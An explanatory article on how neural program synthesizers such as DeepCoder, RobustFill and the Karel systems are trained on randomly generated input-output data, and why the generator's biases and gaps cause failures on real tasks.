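# Programming by example: how neural synthesizers are trained on synthetic input-output data, and why that data can mislead

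## How a neural network learns to write programs from examples

Programming by example is the task of finding a program from a few examples of what it should do. A person supplies some inputs, each with the output they want. A system called a synthesizer returns a program that reproduces those pairs and, ideally, also gives the right output on new inputs. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s. The best-known product of this work is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. The user types a few results by hand next to a column of text, and Excel infers the edit and fills in the rest.

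Since 2016, researchers have also built synthesizers from neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that training tunes on data. Very few real tasks exist for this training, so most of the data come from randomly generating programs and running them. Most of these systems write programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of task, such as editing strings or lists. A DSL reduces the number of candidate programs, but it also determines which tasks have a solution.

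### Consistent programs and the intended program

In an example from *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017), a user has a column of month names and shows that January becomes jan, February becomes feb and March becomes mar. The intended program takes the first three characters and puts them in lower case, so April should become apr and May should become may.

Suppose the user had shown only March. "Take the first three letters" and "drop the last two letters" both fit, as does a program that ignores its input and always prints "mar". All three are consistent programs, meaning that they reproduce every example shown, but the user intended only one of them. The first two also agree on April, but on May the first gives "may" and the second gives "m". Adding January as an example rules out the second and third programs. Others remain, because in a general-purpose language any finite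 set of examples fits infinitely many programs that disagree on other inputs, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out. Small languages can also have many consistent programs. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in *Program Synthesis*, estimate that the single example "John Smith" to "Smith, J." may fit millions of FlashFill programs, and that the number of consistent programs in data-cleaning languages can reach 10²⁰.

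So researchers hold some examples back. Devlin and colleagues show the synthesizer four pairs per task and hold back six. They count a task as solved only if the returned program gets all six right. The share of tasks solved is the generalization accuracy.

In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) call this problem program aliasing, meaning that several programs fit the same examples but behave differently on other inputs. Their example uses Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot that can put down and pick up markers on a grid. One program makes the robot put down a marker, move forward and turn left, and repeats this four times. Another repeats the same actions for as long as the robot stands on a cell without a marker. On an empty grid the results are identical, because four repetitions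 bring the robot back to its first marker, where the second program stops. If the robot starts on a cell that already holds a marker, the second program does nothing, while the first still repeats the actions four times.

### Where the training data come from

Training a network takes a very large number of solved tasks. Devlin and colleagues knew of only a few hundred real FlashFill tasks, and their test set held 205. Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, wanted millions of programs. They noted that a 2013 predecessor had learned from 280 hand-built tasks, too few for anything but a simple model. Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019), in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, explain the shortage by noting that people have written little code in these small languages and that no standard collection exists of the inputs and outputs real users would give. The web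 holds enormous amounts of Python, but Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, note that no comparable collection pairs runnable snippets with representative inputs and outputs.

Researchers therefore build a generator, which consists of a program sampler, an input sampler and some filters. The program sampler draws a program from the DSL, either by expanding the grammar at random or by listing every program up to some length. The input sampler draws a handful of inputs, often five. The computer then runs the program on each input and records the output. This step takes almost no compute and never produces a wrong label, which is a large part of the method's appeal. The filters remove useless items. DeepCoder's filters, for instance, remove programs that contain a variable with no effect on the result and programs that have a shorter equivalent.

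Inputs need more care than programs because many inputs make a program fail. If a string program fetches the fourth number in a text, Devlin and colleagues generate only texts with at least four numbers. For lists of integers, Balog and colleagues fix a range for the output and work backwards through the program to find inputs that keep the output in that range. Other groups draw inputs without regard to the program and discard those that make it fail, and some also discard the program if they cannot find enough valid inputs in time. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (Shin, Kant and colleagues, 2019) describes the requirement that program and input suit each other as an unpredictable filter, because it makes the final mix of data hard to control.

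The network takes the input-output pairs and assigns probabilities to programs, usually one token (such as a function name or a parameter) at a time. DeepCoder's network, however, predicts only which functions the program contains. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the program that produced the pairs gets a higher probability. At test time the true program is unknown, so the synthesizer collects probable programs from the network, either by random sampling or by beam search, which extends several partial programs side by side and keeps the best. It runs each candidate on the user's inputs and discards any that get an output wrong. Of the remaining programs, Bunel and colleagues return the most probable, and Li and Ellis return one at random.

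*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) still draws a program from a training distribution and then draws inputs from a distribution that depends on the program. But its model predicts the output for a new input and never sees the program's text.

### The training objective and its optimum

Let G(P) be the probability that the generator produces program P, and G(X | P) the probability that it then draws the set of inputs X. Running the program gives the outputs Y. Let q(P | X, Y) be the probability that the network assigns to P when it receives X and Y. Training looks for the parameters that maximize

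average of log q(P | X, Y), over programs P and inputs X drawn from G.

Devlin, Bunel, and Li and Ellis all use this objective, though their notation varies. The logarithm heavily penalizes a model that gives the true program a probability near zero.

To find the q that scores best, sort the training samples into groups with identical examples. Within a group X and Y are the same, while the programs behind them may differ. Let r(P) be the share of the group's samples that came from program P. The group's average score is the sum over all programs of

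r(P) × log q(P | X, Y),

and a standard inequality (Gibbs' inequality) says that this sum is largest when q equals r for every program. The network receives the same input for every sample in the group, so it has no way to do better than match the shares. Those shares follow from how the generator works. A program contributes to the group only if it turns X into Y, and it does so as often as the generator draws that program and then draws those inputs. The best possible q is therefore

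q(P | X, Y) proportional to G(P) × G(X | P) if P turns X into Y, and zero otherwise.

The result is a Bayesian posterior. G(P) is the prior, the probability of each program before seeing any examples, and the posterior is what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing them, provided that the task came from the generator. If the generator filters its output, G must be the distribution after filtering.

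Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, showed that for synthetic training data in general, the usual loss equals, up to a constant, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the generator's posterior and the network's output. This divergence measures the gap between the two and is zero only when they match. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved a corresponding result for networks that predict a missing output directly.

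A network reaches the optimum only if it is flexible enough and training finds the best parameters. Some evidence suggests that networks can come close. Müller and colleagues trained a network on random functions from a Gaussian process, a model whose exact posterior can be computed, and the network's predictions were almost impossible to tell from the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly small gap for a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on a statistical estimation problem. Neither experiment involved programs, where the set of possible answers is far larger, so it is safest to treat the formula as a description of what training pushes towards.

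Bunel and colleagues object that the training objective penalizes correct programs. If the generator wrote a Karel program that loops exactly four times and the network prefers one with an open-ended loop, the loss for that sample goes up even though both programs fit the examples. Over the whole training set, however, the generator also produces the open-ended version, so the optimal network gives both programs some probability. The objection is stronger when different programs compute the same function, such as sorting a list once and sorting it twice. These programs divide the function's probability between them, so the single most probable program may compute a less probable function. DeepCoder partly avoids this by filtering out programs that have shorter equivalents.

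### How the generator settles ambiguous examples

In DeepCoder's language, the function HEAD returns the first element of a list and MAXIMUM returns the largest, so both fit the examples [3, 1, 2] gives 3 and [5, 4] gives 5. Suppose that the generator draws HEAD nine times as often as MAXIMUM and draws its lists in the same way for both, so that G(X | P) cancels. Leaving other programs aside, the optimum gives HEAD a probability of 0.9 and MAXIMUM 0.1, and a synthesizer that returns the most probable program returns HEAD. Running the two programs on the examples can't rule out either one, since both pass.

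On fresh tasks from the same generator, the network is right 90% of the time when it sees these examples, because 90% of such tasks come from HEAD. But suppose 60% of the users who type these examples want the largest element. The network is then right only 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Further training would only bring q closer to 0.9. A third example, [2, 7] gives 7, would rule out HEAD. If the generator instead drew the two functions in the users' proportions, the trained network would return MAXIMUM and be right 60% of the time.

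Clymo and colleagues point out that researchers typically use the same generator for the training and test sets, and often ignore the mismatch with real use because they have no real data to compare with. A test set made this way would show the 90% but not the 40%.

The training data might not even contain the ambiguity. In a list of n different numbers in random order, the first is the largest with probability 1/n. Given one list of three elements and one of two, HEAD and MAXIMUM therefore return the same outputs one time in six. Given five lists of twenty elements, they do so about once in 3.2 million. A generator that favours long lists almost never produces the ambiguous case, though users who type short lists often will. Balog and colleagues acknowledged that their five examples, with integers up to 256 in size, were probably more informative than typical ones.

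Replacing the random generator with a language model trained on human code gives a different prior, perhaps one closer to what people want, but the answer still depends on that prior. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* explicitly uses a language model as the prior and updates it as examples arrive. Its experiments show that miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, limits the method's accuracy.

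### Inputs that give the program away

The factor G(X | P) cancelled for HEAD and MAXIMUM because both got the same sort of list, but often it does not cancel. DeepCoder's integers run from -256 to 255, and 16² is 256, so a program that squares every element needs inputs between -15 and 15 to keep its outputs in range. A simplified generator might draw inputs for squaring programs evenly from those 31 values, and inputs for every other program evenly from all 512.

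The probability that five values drawn from the wide range all fall in the narrow range is (31/512)⁵, or about 0.8 in a million. The inputs for a squaring program always fall in the narrow range. Even without the outputs, any particular set of five small inputs is therefore about 1.2 million times as likely to be drawn for a squaring program as for one that uses the wide range.

People tend to type small numbers. If a user shows that [2, 0, 0, 2, 2] becomes [4, 0, 0, 4, 4], both doubling and squaring fit, but small inputs favour squaring because the generator draws its inputs from a narrower range. Even if the generator draws the doubling program a thousand times as often, a network that minimizes training loss will favour squaring by more than a thousand to one. (DeepCoder's actual procedure narrows the inputs for doubling too, to the range from -128 to 127. That cuts the factor by which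 these inputs favour squaring from 1.2 million to about 38,000, which still outweighs the thousandfold preference for doubling.) In longer programs, where later steps hide the squares, a network can lower its loss by using the size of the inputs without learning how they relate to the outputs, and this shortcut works on every test task from the same generator.

A generator can avoid the leak by drawing the program and inputs independently and discarding both if the run fails. For the combinations that survive, G(P) × G(X | P) is proportional to the original probability of the program, so small inputs no longer make squaring more likely. But a squaring program with five input values survives less than once in a million draws, so the training set contains almost none.

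### Tasks outside the training data

The derivation compared samples that share the same examples. If the generator never produces some pair (X, Y), there are no samples to compare, and every q scores equally well on that pair. The theorem of Müller and colleagues has a matching condition, because it shows that the best network agrees with the posterior only where the posterior is defined. Where the posterior is undefined, the network still produces an output, which depends on its architecture and on chance variation in training.

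The problem is worse when the examples are ordinary but the generator never produces the intended program. Training then favours other programs that fit the same examples and drives the probability of the right one towards zero. Shin and colleagues found such a gap in a Karel dataset. Every training program contained at least two actions and at least one move, so the dataset had no program that only puts down a marker.

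Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) formally distinguish two kinds using a distribution's support, the set of items with a probability above zero. Under density shift, the training and test distributions have the same support, but items appear in different proportions, as with HEAD and MAXIMUM. Under support shift, the test items lie entirely outside the training support, as with the one-action Karel program.

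According to the formula, density shift should do limited damage. The right program keeps some probability, and if it is the only program consistent with the examples, its probability is 1 regardless of the generator's proportions. A perfectly trained network would therefore suffer only when several programs fit the examples. Real networks also do badly on items that were rare in training, because they learn little about those items from finite training.

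Outside programming, Le and colleagues found that even a small shift in the data can do harm when they trained networks to read Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots. They trained the networks on imitations of Wikipedia's and Facebook's Captchas. The networks read more than 90% of new imitations correctly, but almost none of the 500 real Captchas from each site. Changing the letter spacing by one pixel cut the rate on Wikipedia-style images from 93.6% to 65.2%, and faint noise cut it to 24.0%. The researchers then added random elastic distortions to the generator, so that it covered more variation than the real images show, and the rates on real Captchas rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook.

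They advise making the generator as realistic as possible and, where it must be wrong, making it too broad. For programs, this advice helps more when the generator never produces some programs than when it produces them in the wrong proportions. If the generator drew HEAD and MAXIMUM equally often, the network would give the two even odds, although 60% of the users want MAXIMUM.

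## The first systems and the case for random training data (2016-2017)

### FlashFill, the system to beat

The first neural synthesizers had a strong competitor in FlashFill, which needed no training data. FlashFill grew out of a study of Excel help forums. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) noticed that people asking for help with text edits mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. Gulwani designed a small language for such edits. A program in this language joins pieces of text, each of which is either a constant or copied from the input. The language also has loops and conditionals, so one program can treat differently formatted rows differently.

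The algorithm works backwards from the output. Suppose the output is the phone number 425-706-7709. There are 2,048 ways to cut its twelve characters into consecutive pieces, but only 78 stretches that could serve as a piece. For each stretch, FlashFill finds every expression that produces it from the input, and it stores the results in a graph that represents all the combinations at once. In *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) list some ways to get 706 from that number: the second number, the second-to-last run of letters or digits, and the text between the first and last hyphens. Each further example yields another set of programs, and FlashFill keeps only those that belong to every set. If the user adds 206-555-0134-12 and wants 555, only "the second number" still works of these three.

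Handwritten rules then rank the remaining programs. They favour programs that are short, that copy from the input rather than type a constant, and that define positions by a pattern rather than by counting characters. Gulwani tested the algorithm on more than 100 tasks from the forums and the Excel team. It took less than 0.1 seconds per task on average, and users needed one to four rounds of examples. Gulwani found no task that the language could express but the algorithm could not solve, though the forums had also influenced the design of the language.

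### Writing the whole program

In *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (2016), Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues objected that systems of this kind take a lot of expert work to build. They wanted a network to learn the search from generated data. Their language covers much of the FlashFill language but has no conditionals. A program in it can turn "Michael Johnson" into "Johnson, M." by taking the text after the last space, then adding a comma, a space, the input's first character and a full stop.

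They listed every program of up to 13 instructions and divided the list into training, validation and test programs. The limit kept the list to a manageable size, and they argued that longer programs are only combinations of these. They then used a set of rules to generate input strings on which each program would run. The training set held nearly five million programs, but they trained the network on fewer than two million of them.

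The network builds a program as a tree, starting from one placeholder that stands for the whole program. At each step it uses a grammar rule to replace a placeholder, which may add new placeholders, and it stops when none are left. To choose the replacement, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each remaining placeholder and another for each rule. The larger the dot product of the two, the more probable the replacement. A good choice depends on the rest of the program, so before each step the network passes information from the tips of the tree up to the root and back down. With 100 attempts per task, it solved 91% of the generated test tasks, while a plainer network that wrote the program symbol by symbol solved 42%.

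An attempt here means a program sampled from the network. Parisotto and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the samples gave the same outputs as the hidden program on the example inputs. That is a test of consistency, and it is easier to pass than a test on held-out inputs. They then gave the system 238 real tasks from the Excel team and help forums. The best network's results on both kinds of task depend heavily on the number of samples:

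| Programs sampled per task | Generated test tasks solved | Real tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 13% |
| 50 | 89% | 21% |
| 100 | 94% | 23% |
| 300 | 97% | not reported |
| 1,000 | not reported | 34% |
| 2,000 | not reported | 38% |

Clymo and colleagues cite this system as scoring 97% on synthetic data and 38% on real data. Both figures are right, but they were measured with different numbers of samples. With 100 samples each, the scores are 94% and 23%, a wider gap than the usual citation suggests. The synthetic and real scores also come from different networks, which received ten and five input-output pairs per task, respectively. A network trained on ten pairs solved only about 29% of the real tasks, which surprised the system's researchers. One of their guesses was that extra pairs leave fewer consistent programs to find.

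Most of the gap comes from support shift: many real tasks need a longer program than any in the training data. The smallest program that solves a real task has between 4 and 63 instructions, and only 110 of the 238 tasks can be solved with 13 or fewer, the maximum in training. The network solved 91 of those 110 tasks (82.7%) and none of the other 128. If it had solved 97% of the 110, its overall score would have been 45%, so the tasks that need longer programs account for about 52 of the 59 points between 97% and 38%. Although longer programs are combinations of short ones, the network did not produce the combinations after seeing the parts in training.

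Some of the remaining seven points are near misses. In one task, which was to turn "Bill Gates" into "Mr. Bill Gates", the network found a program that leaves out the space after "Mr."

### Predicting functions to guide a search

DeepCoder, which also appeared in November 2016, gives its network a smaller task. Balog and colleagues wanted to solve simple problems from programming competitions. Their language works on integers and lists of integers, and a program is a sequence of function calls, each of which can use the original inputs or any earlier result. The language has 15 functions, such as SORT, REVERSE, SUM and FILTER. Five of them take one of 19 smaller operations as a parameter, such as "multiply by 4" or "is negative". The language has no explicit loops or branches, although functions such as FILTER loop and branch internally.

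One of DeepCoder's example programs keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. Given [-17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11], it returns [-12, -20, -32, -36, -68]. A person who saw only the two lists could guess much about the program, because the output numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order. DeepCoder's network learns to pick up such clues. It turns each input-output pair into a vector, averages the vectors of the five pairs, and outputs 34 probabilities, one for each function or small operation that the program might contain. It doesn't predict their order or how they fit together.

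A conventional search then looks for a program consistent with the examples. The most successful method in the experiments, which Balog and colleagues call "sort and add", starts with the few functions the network rates most probable and tries every program that uses only those. If none is consistent, it adds the next most probable function and starts again. Balog and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the time to search programs of length T with C functions is proportional to C to the power T. For programs of length five, searching with all 34 functions then takes about 45 million units of time. If the ten most probable functions include all the ones the program needs, the last round takes 100,000 units, and the nine smaller rounds before it add about 121,000 more. A wrong guess by the network slows the search but doesn't make the task impossible, because the search eventually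 adds the missing function.

The researchers also trained a network to write whole programs in this language, but it did badly. It needed a time limit of 292 seconds per task to solve 20% of the test programs of length three, while sort and add with the 34 probabilities needed 1.3 milliseconds. The researchers did not rule out that a better network or training procedure would close this gap.

The main comparison was between searches with and without the network. The baseline ordered functions by how often they occur in the generated programs, so it had the prior but ignored the examples. On 500 test programs of length three, the network cut the time limit needed to solve 60% of the tasks from 861 to 27 milliseconds for sort and add, and from 314 to 110 milliseconds for a depth-first search that used the probabilities only to decide what to try first. Balog and colleagues also trained a network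 on programs of length four and used it to find programs of length five, where there are about ten billion candidates, and it again gave large speedups. The system of Parisotto and colleagues did not manage this kind of extrapolation. The success here is partly due to the search, which decides the length of the program and can bring in functions the network missed.

It is unclear how much this shows about real problems. Balog and colleagues made sure that every test program behaved differently from every training program on at least one input, so the network could not have succeeded by memorizing programs. But the test inputs came from the same sampler as the training inputs, so any shortcut that relied on how the sampler chose inputs would work in the test too. A program also counted as a success if it was consistent with the five examples, and it was not checked on held-out inputs.

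The network's mistakes show why this kind of test can't establish what the network has learned. It tends to confuse HEAD, LAST, ACCESS, MINIMUM and MAXIMUM, all of which pick one element from a list. When a program squares its numbers, the network often predicts multiplication instead, and Balog and colleagues suppose this happens because both can produce large values. The sampler could also be responsible, since multiplying two lists, like squaring, needs small inputs to keep the results in range. A network that relied only on the size of the inputs would make the same mistake as one that had partly learned the arithmetic.

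The closest thing to an outside test was a set of nine programs that the researchers based on problems from competition websites. One finds the total price of the k cheapest paintings in a shop by sorting the prices, taking the first k and adding them up. The researchers kept equivalents of all nine programs out of the training data, gave the network five examples of each and published its predictions. But they had picked problems that the language could express in a few lines, and they said that most competition problems were beyond it.

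### RobustFill and the argument from semantics

RobustFill returned to spreadsheets and to writing whole programs. Three of its six authors had worked on the system of Parisotto and colleagues. Devlin and colleagues made the language richer. The new version allows any printable character as a constant, can apply one function to the result of another, and includes GetSpan, a function that extracts the text between two patterns, such as from the first opening bracket to the end of the last number. It still has no conditionals or loops. It has about 30 million different expressions, and a program can join several of them.

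The generator builds each program by picking a length of up to ten expressions and drawing each expression independently. It fills the inputs with random characters, constrained only so that the program can run, and discards cases whose output is empty or longer than 100 characters. The resulting examples contain no real names, dates or addresses and look nothing like spreadsheet data. In one, the input is "Ud 9:25, JV3 Obb" and the output is "2525, JV3 ObbUd92", because the program joins the third run of letters or digits, everything after the colon, and the first four letters or digits. In a day of training on two graphics cards, the network processed 256 million such programs, each with four input-output pairs.

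The network reads each pair character by character and writes the program one token at a time. It uses attention, a mechanism that lets it refer back to particular characters of the input and output at every step. Four copies of the network with the same weights each process one pair, and they pool their results before choosing each token. A beam search collects up to 1,000 candidate programs. In the best version, the search also runs each partial program as soon as an expression is complete, and drops the program if its output so far doesn't match the beginning of the desired output.

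On the 205 real tasks, this version reached a generalization accuracy of 92%. Excel's FlashFill, which Devlin and colleagues note was developed on exactly these tasks, also scored 92%. They give 34% for the earlier neural system, which matches the result of Parisotto and colleagues for 1,000 samples. That result was on 238 tasks, with no mention of held-out pairs, so it is not strictly comparable with the 92%, but the 58-point gap is too large for these differences to explain.

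Devlin and colleagues attribute the gain to attention and the richer language, since about 20% of the tasks can't be solved without GetSpan. Their results suggest that the training-data generator mattered as well. Their plainest network, without attention, solved 56% of the tasks with a beam of 1,000, though in the earlier study a plain network had done far worse than the tree-building one. Besides the new language, this network had many more training programs, with up to ten expressions each. The earlier system had failed on every real task that needed four or more pieces.

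Devlin and colleagues' intuition for why training on random strings works is that the model learns "function semantics, rather than a particular data distribution". On this view, a network that has learned what "take the third number" does to random characters will also recognize it in a column of addresses. Unrealistic training data would then be harmless, and might even be useful, because random strings contain no regularities for the network to rely on.

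The 92% is evidence for this, and better evidence than DeepCoder's, because the test tasks came from people and not from the generator. But when the network had only one attempt, its program was consistent with the examples about half the time, and Devlin and colleagues concluded that the semantics it had learned were "still far from perfect". The remaining success came from trying many candidates and running them. The interpreter, the part of the system that runs programs, executes every function correctly, so the network only has to get a right program somewhere into the beam. Devlin and colleagues also trained a second network on the same data to write the output text directly, which left no programs to run and check. It solved 53% of the tasks, against 81% for a similar program-writing network with a beam of 100.

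People also built knowledge of real tasks into the language, partly by studying what spreadsheet users ask for. A random program in a language of substrings, letter cases and delimiters is therefore a plausible spreadsheet edit, unlike a random Python program.

The optimum in the previous section implies that the generator's preferences matter little when the examples rule out almost every wrong program. Four pairs of fairly long strings often do that, and Devlin and colleagues observe that a program consistent with the examples is likely to be right on new inputs. Where the examples are ambiguous, RobustFill can go wrong. In one task, the user wants "+44-118-909-3574" to become "44.118.909.3574". All four examples have a two-digit country code, and RobustFill returned a program that takes the first two digits. On a fifth number, +386 1 5800 839, the program produced 38 where the user wanted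 386. A program that takes the first number would have fit the four examples just as well.

The 2016 system's failures on long programs count against the argument but don't refute it, because a network could learn exactly what each function does and still give almost no probability to a program length absent from its training data. The failures do show that learning the functions isn't enough for transfer if the generator leaves out the programs that people need. RobustFill avoided the problem by sampling longer programs. It also avoided the harder cases, since none of its programs can loop or branch. Two years later, Shin and colleagues found that the success did not carry over to a language with both loops and branches.

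### Why synthetic scores say so little

Devlin and colleagues left most of their results on generated tasks out of the main paper because a researcher can make a synthetic test "arbitrarily easy or difficult" by changing the generator, so the score means little by itself. Nearly any network would score high on one-expression programs and low on ten-expression programs with short, uninformative inputs. They reported that networks that did better on their generated validation set also tended to do better on the real tasks, so a synthetic score is useful for choosing between networks trained on the same data. But a score of 97% on tasks from one generator isn't comparable with 92% on real tasks, or with 97% on tasks from another generator.

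The paper's best-known result, the network's robustness to typing errors, depends more on synthetic data than the 92% result does. The real tasks contained no errors, so the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced random characters in the four visible examples. They had also trained this version of the network on examples with random character errors. They changed the synthesizer to return the program whose outputs were the fewest character edits away from the examples, rather than require an exact match. Accuracy then fell by about two points for each added error. With errors in the examples, RobustFill solved 80% of the tasks and Excel's FlashFill solved 6%.

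FlashFill's collapse is expected, because its algorithm keeps only programs that reproduce every example exactly. Gulwani's original prototype had a partial remedy. When one user typed "Kimberley, J." next to the name Kimberly Jones, the prototype found a program that fit the other examples but no condition that set this row apart, so it prompted the user to check whether they had meant "Kimberly, J." Devlin and colleagues tested the Excel 2016 version through a macro and scored only the final outputs, so a system would have got no credit for such a prompt.

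The comparison shows that a learned synthesizer can tolerate errors that break a system built on exact matching. It is less clear how well it would handle the mistakes people actually make, because the 80% was measured on errors much like those in the training data. Random errors almost never agree with each other, while someone who misspells a name may well misspell it the same way in two rows.

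## The Karel experiments that showed what the networks had learned (2018-2019)

RobustFill did well on real spreadsheet tasks after training on random strings, but its programs could not loop or branch. Programs in Karel, the robot language from the earlier example of program aliasing, can do both. In 2018, Bunel and colleagues applied much the same method to Karel and reported good results on a synthetic test set. When Shin and colleagues retrained the network and tested it on new grids and programs, it failed most of the tasks, including some with programs only one step long.

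### The robot and its language

Karel's robot stands on a rectangular grid with 2 to 16 cells on each side. A cell can be empty, contain a wall or hold up to nine markers. The robot can move forward one cell, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. A program can repeat a block of actions a fixed number of times, repeat it while a condition holds, or run it only if a condition holds. The conditions can check only whether there is a wall in front of the robot, to its left or to its right, and whether its own cell holds a marker. The language has no variables, so a program has almost no way to store information except by moving the robot or leaving markers.

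The program "while the way ahead is clear, move" takes the robot to the next wall, however far away it is. If the only example shows a robot three cells from a wall, "move three times" fits as well, and telling the two programs apart requires a grid with a different distance. A set of Karel examples therefore has to be varied enough to reveal a program's loops and branches.

An introductory programming course at Stanford University uses Karel and gives students several pairs of input and output grids to work from, according to *Neural Program Meta-Induction* (2017). The network in that study predicted how a program would change a new grid without writing the program. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) credits Bunel and colleagues with the first model to write Karel programs.

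To make training data, Bunel and colleagues drew random programs from the language and removed those that had no visible effect or contained pointless steps, such as a left turn straight after a right turn. They ran each remaining program on many random grids and kept six input-output pairs, chosen so that at least one triggered each condition in the program. The network receives five of the pairs, and the sixth is held out for testing. The training set has just over 1.1 million programs and the test set has 2,500.

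The network resembles RobustFill's, except that it reads grids instead of text. It represents each cell by 16 numbers, each 0 or 1. Four show which way the robot is facing if it is in that cell, one marks a wall and one marks the edge of the grid. The other ten show how many markers the cell holds, with one for each count from one to ten. A convolutional network, a type often used for images, condenses each pair of grids into a vector. A recurrent network then writes the program from these vectors.

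### Rewarding any program that works

With the usual training objective, this network's most probable program solved 71.91% of the test tasks but matched the generator's program token for token on only 39.94%. On about 32% of the tasks, then, the network wrote a different program that also worked on all six grids, and the training objective would have penalized that program.

Bunel and colleagues therefore continued the training with reinforcement learning, in which the network proposes programs and receives a reward for good ones. A program's reward R(P) is 1 if the program gives the right output on all six grids and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the parameters that maximize the expected reward,

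sum over all programs P of q(P | X, Y) × R(P),

averaged over the training tasks. Nobody can compute a sum over all programs. The standard shortcut is to sample some programs from the network and average their rewards, but a network that has already had a lot of training tends to produce the same program again and again. With this shortcut, accuracy fell to 68.39%.

The researchers then used a beam search to collect the 64 most probable programs, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the expected reward over those 64 exactly. Accuracy rose to 75.72%. But the 64 programs were often trivial variations on one idea, such as the same program with four extra left turns. The next version gave the network the reward if at least one of five programs drawn from the 64 was right. If w is the total probability of the wrong programs, the expected reward is 1 − w⁵. A network that gives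 half its probability to right programs already scores 0.97 by this measure, so it gains little by concentrating its probability on one program. This version reached 76.20%, and an additional penalty for programs that take many steps to run brought it to 77.12%. Exact matches fell to 32.17%, so the network was solving more tasks while reproducing the generator's program less often.

Reinforcement learning helped most when there was little data. With only 10,000 training programs, the version that used the beam search solved 25.28% of the tasks, compared with 12.58% for the ordinary network. Reinforcement learning had to start from an ordinarily trained network, because training from scratch gave poor results. The benefit disappeared when the networks had more attempts. The ordinary network had a correct program among its top 50 on 86.37% of the tasks, compared with 85.38% for the best reinforcement-learning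 version.

The new objective removes one of the two problems with aliasing described earlier. Among training samples with identical examples, a program's average reward is the share of samples in which it also gets the held-out grid right, so the best strategy is to put all the probability on the program with the largest share. Programs that compute the same function no longer split the credit, because a program earns a reward whenever it agrees with any of them. However, the network still learns the generator's preferences. On the ambiguous lists from the HEAD and MAXIMUM example, a network trained for reward would still predict HEAD every time.

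A side experiment by Bunel and colleagues gave an early sign of how closely such networks follow their data generator. They added a second network that was given only programs, without the grids, and learned to block tokens that would break Karel's grammar. It mostly agreed with a handwritten grammar checker, but it also blocked some valid tokens, most of them rare in the training data. The researchers considered this an advantage because it would steer the synthesizer away from unlikely programs. It is an advantage only if programs that are rare in the random data are also rare among the programs people want.

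### The same programs on new grids

Shin and colleagues trained the ordinary version of the network on the original data and reached 73.52% on the original test set. They did not repeat the reinforcement learning, but its rewards came from the same kind of grids, so there is little reason to expect that version to be more robust.

Even on the original test set, the score overstates the network's accuracy, because each program is checked on only one held-out grid. For the doctoral thesis *Abstraction, Generalization, and Embodiment in Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin (2020) generated 99 more grids for each test program, imitating the original grids as closely as possible. The network's accuracy fell from 73.5% with one held-out grid to 55.6% with 100, so about a quarter of the programs that passed the usual test were wrong on at least one further grid. Shin warns that the stricter test may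 be too pessimistic, since some of these programs may be reasonable interpretations of the five examples.

In the main experiments, Shin and colleagues kept the test programs but ran them on new kinds of grids, so the programs the network had to find were no harder than before. They chose each grid's height and width uniformly at random from 2 to 16, the proportions of wall cells and marker cells from 0 to 1, and the number of markers in each marked cell from one to nine. They placed the robot at random, facing a random direction. If a program crashed on any of its five grids, for instance by walking into a wall, or if its five runs together did not execute every branch, they discarded all five grids and started again.

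On these grids the network's accuracy was 27.9%. (The paper gives the drop as 44.6 percentage points, but its own figures make it 45.6.)

They then built twelve narrower test sets, each with a single mix of walls and markers. The grids had 10 to 16 cells on each side. The number of markers in a marked cell followed one of three patterns: mostly low, with one marker in half of the cells and two in a quarter; even from one to nine; or mostly high, with nine markers in half of the cells. The network's accuracy on the twelve sets was:

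| Cells with walls | Cells with markers | Mostly low counts | Even counts | Mostly high counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 24.30% | 1.32% | 0.04% |
| 25% | 65% | 21.08% | 2.98% | 0.08% |
| 65% | 25% | 16.63% | 13.31% | 6.63% |
| 85% | 5% | 15.99% | 12.88% | 12.98% |

The number of markers in a cell mattered most. The network solved fewer than one in a thousand tasks where most cells had markers and the marker counts were high.

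Most of the tasks were still solvable on the new grids. A network with the same architecture, trained on a wider range of grids, later solved between 63% and 80% of the tasks in each of these sets, so the original network did not fail because, for instance, too many programs fit the examples. In theory, density shift does little harm when only one program fits the examples, so the failures come from the gap between the real network and the theoretical optimum. The original network had learned how programs act on grids like its training grids, and much of that did not carry over to the new ones.

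Marker counts may have done so much damage because of how the network reads a grid, although Shin and colleagues did not test this. Each count has its own on-off number, so the input does not show that nine markers are one more than eight. Putting down a marker switches off one number and switches on another, and the network has to learn this separately for every count. If high counts were rare in the training data, it would have had little chance to learn what happens there. On this account, the network learned individual cases, whereas the semantics argument for random data assumed it would learn a general rule, such as that putting down a marker adds one to the count.

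### Programs the generator rarely or never wrote

The network also did poorly when the programs changed. Shin and colleagues built one test set of programs with a while loop inside another while loop, and another of programs with a while loop inside an if statement. They tried to match the grids to the original ones so that only the programs would differ. The network solved 0.64% of the tasks with nested loops and 2.23% of those with a loop inside an if statement.

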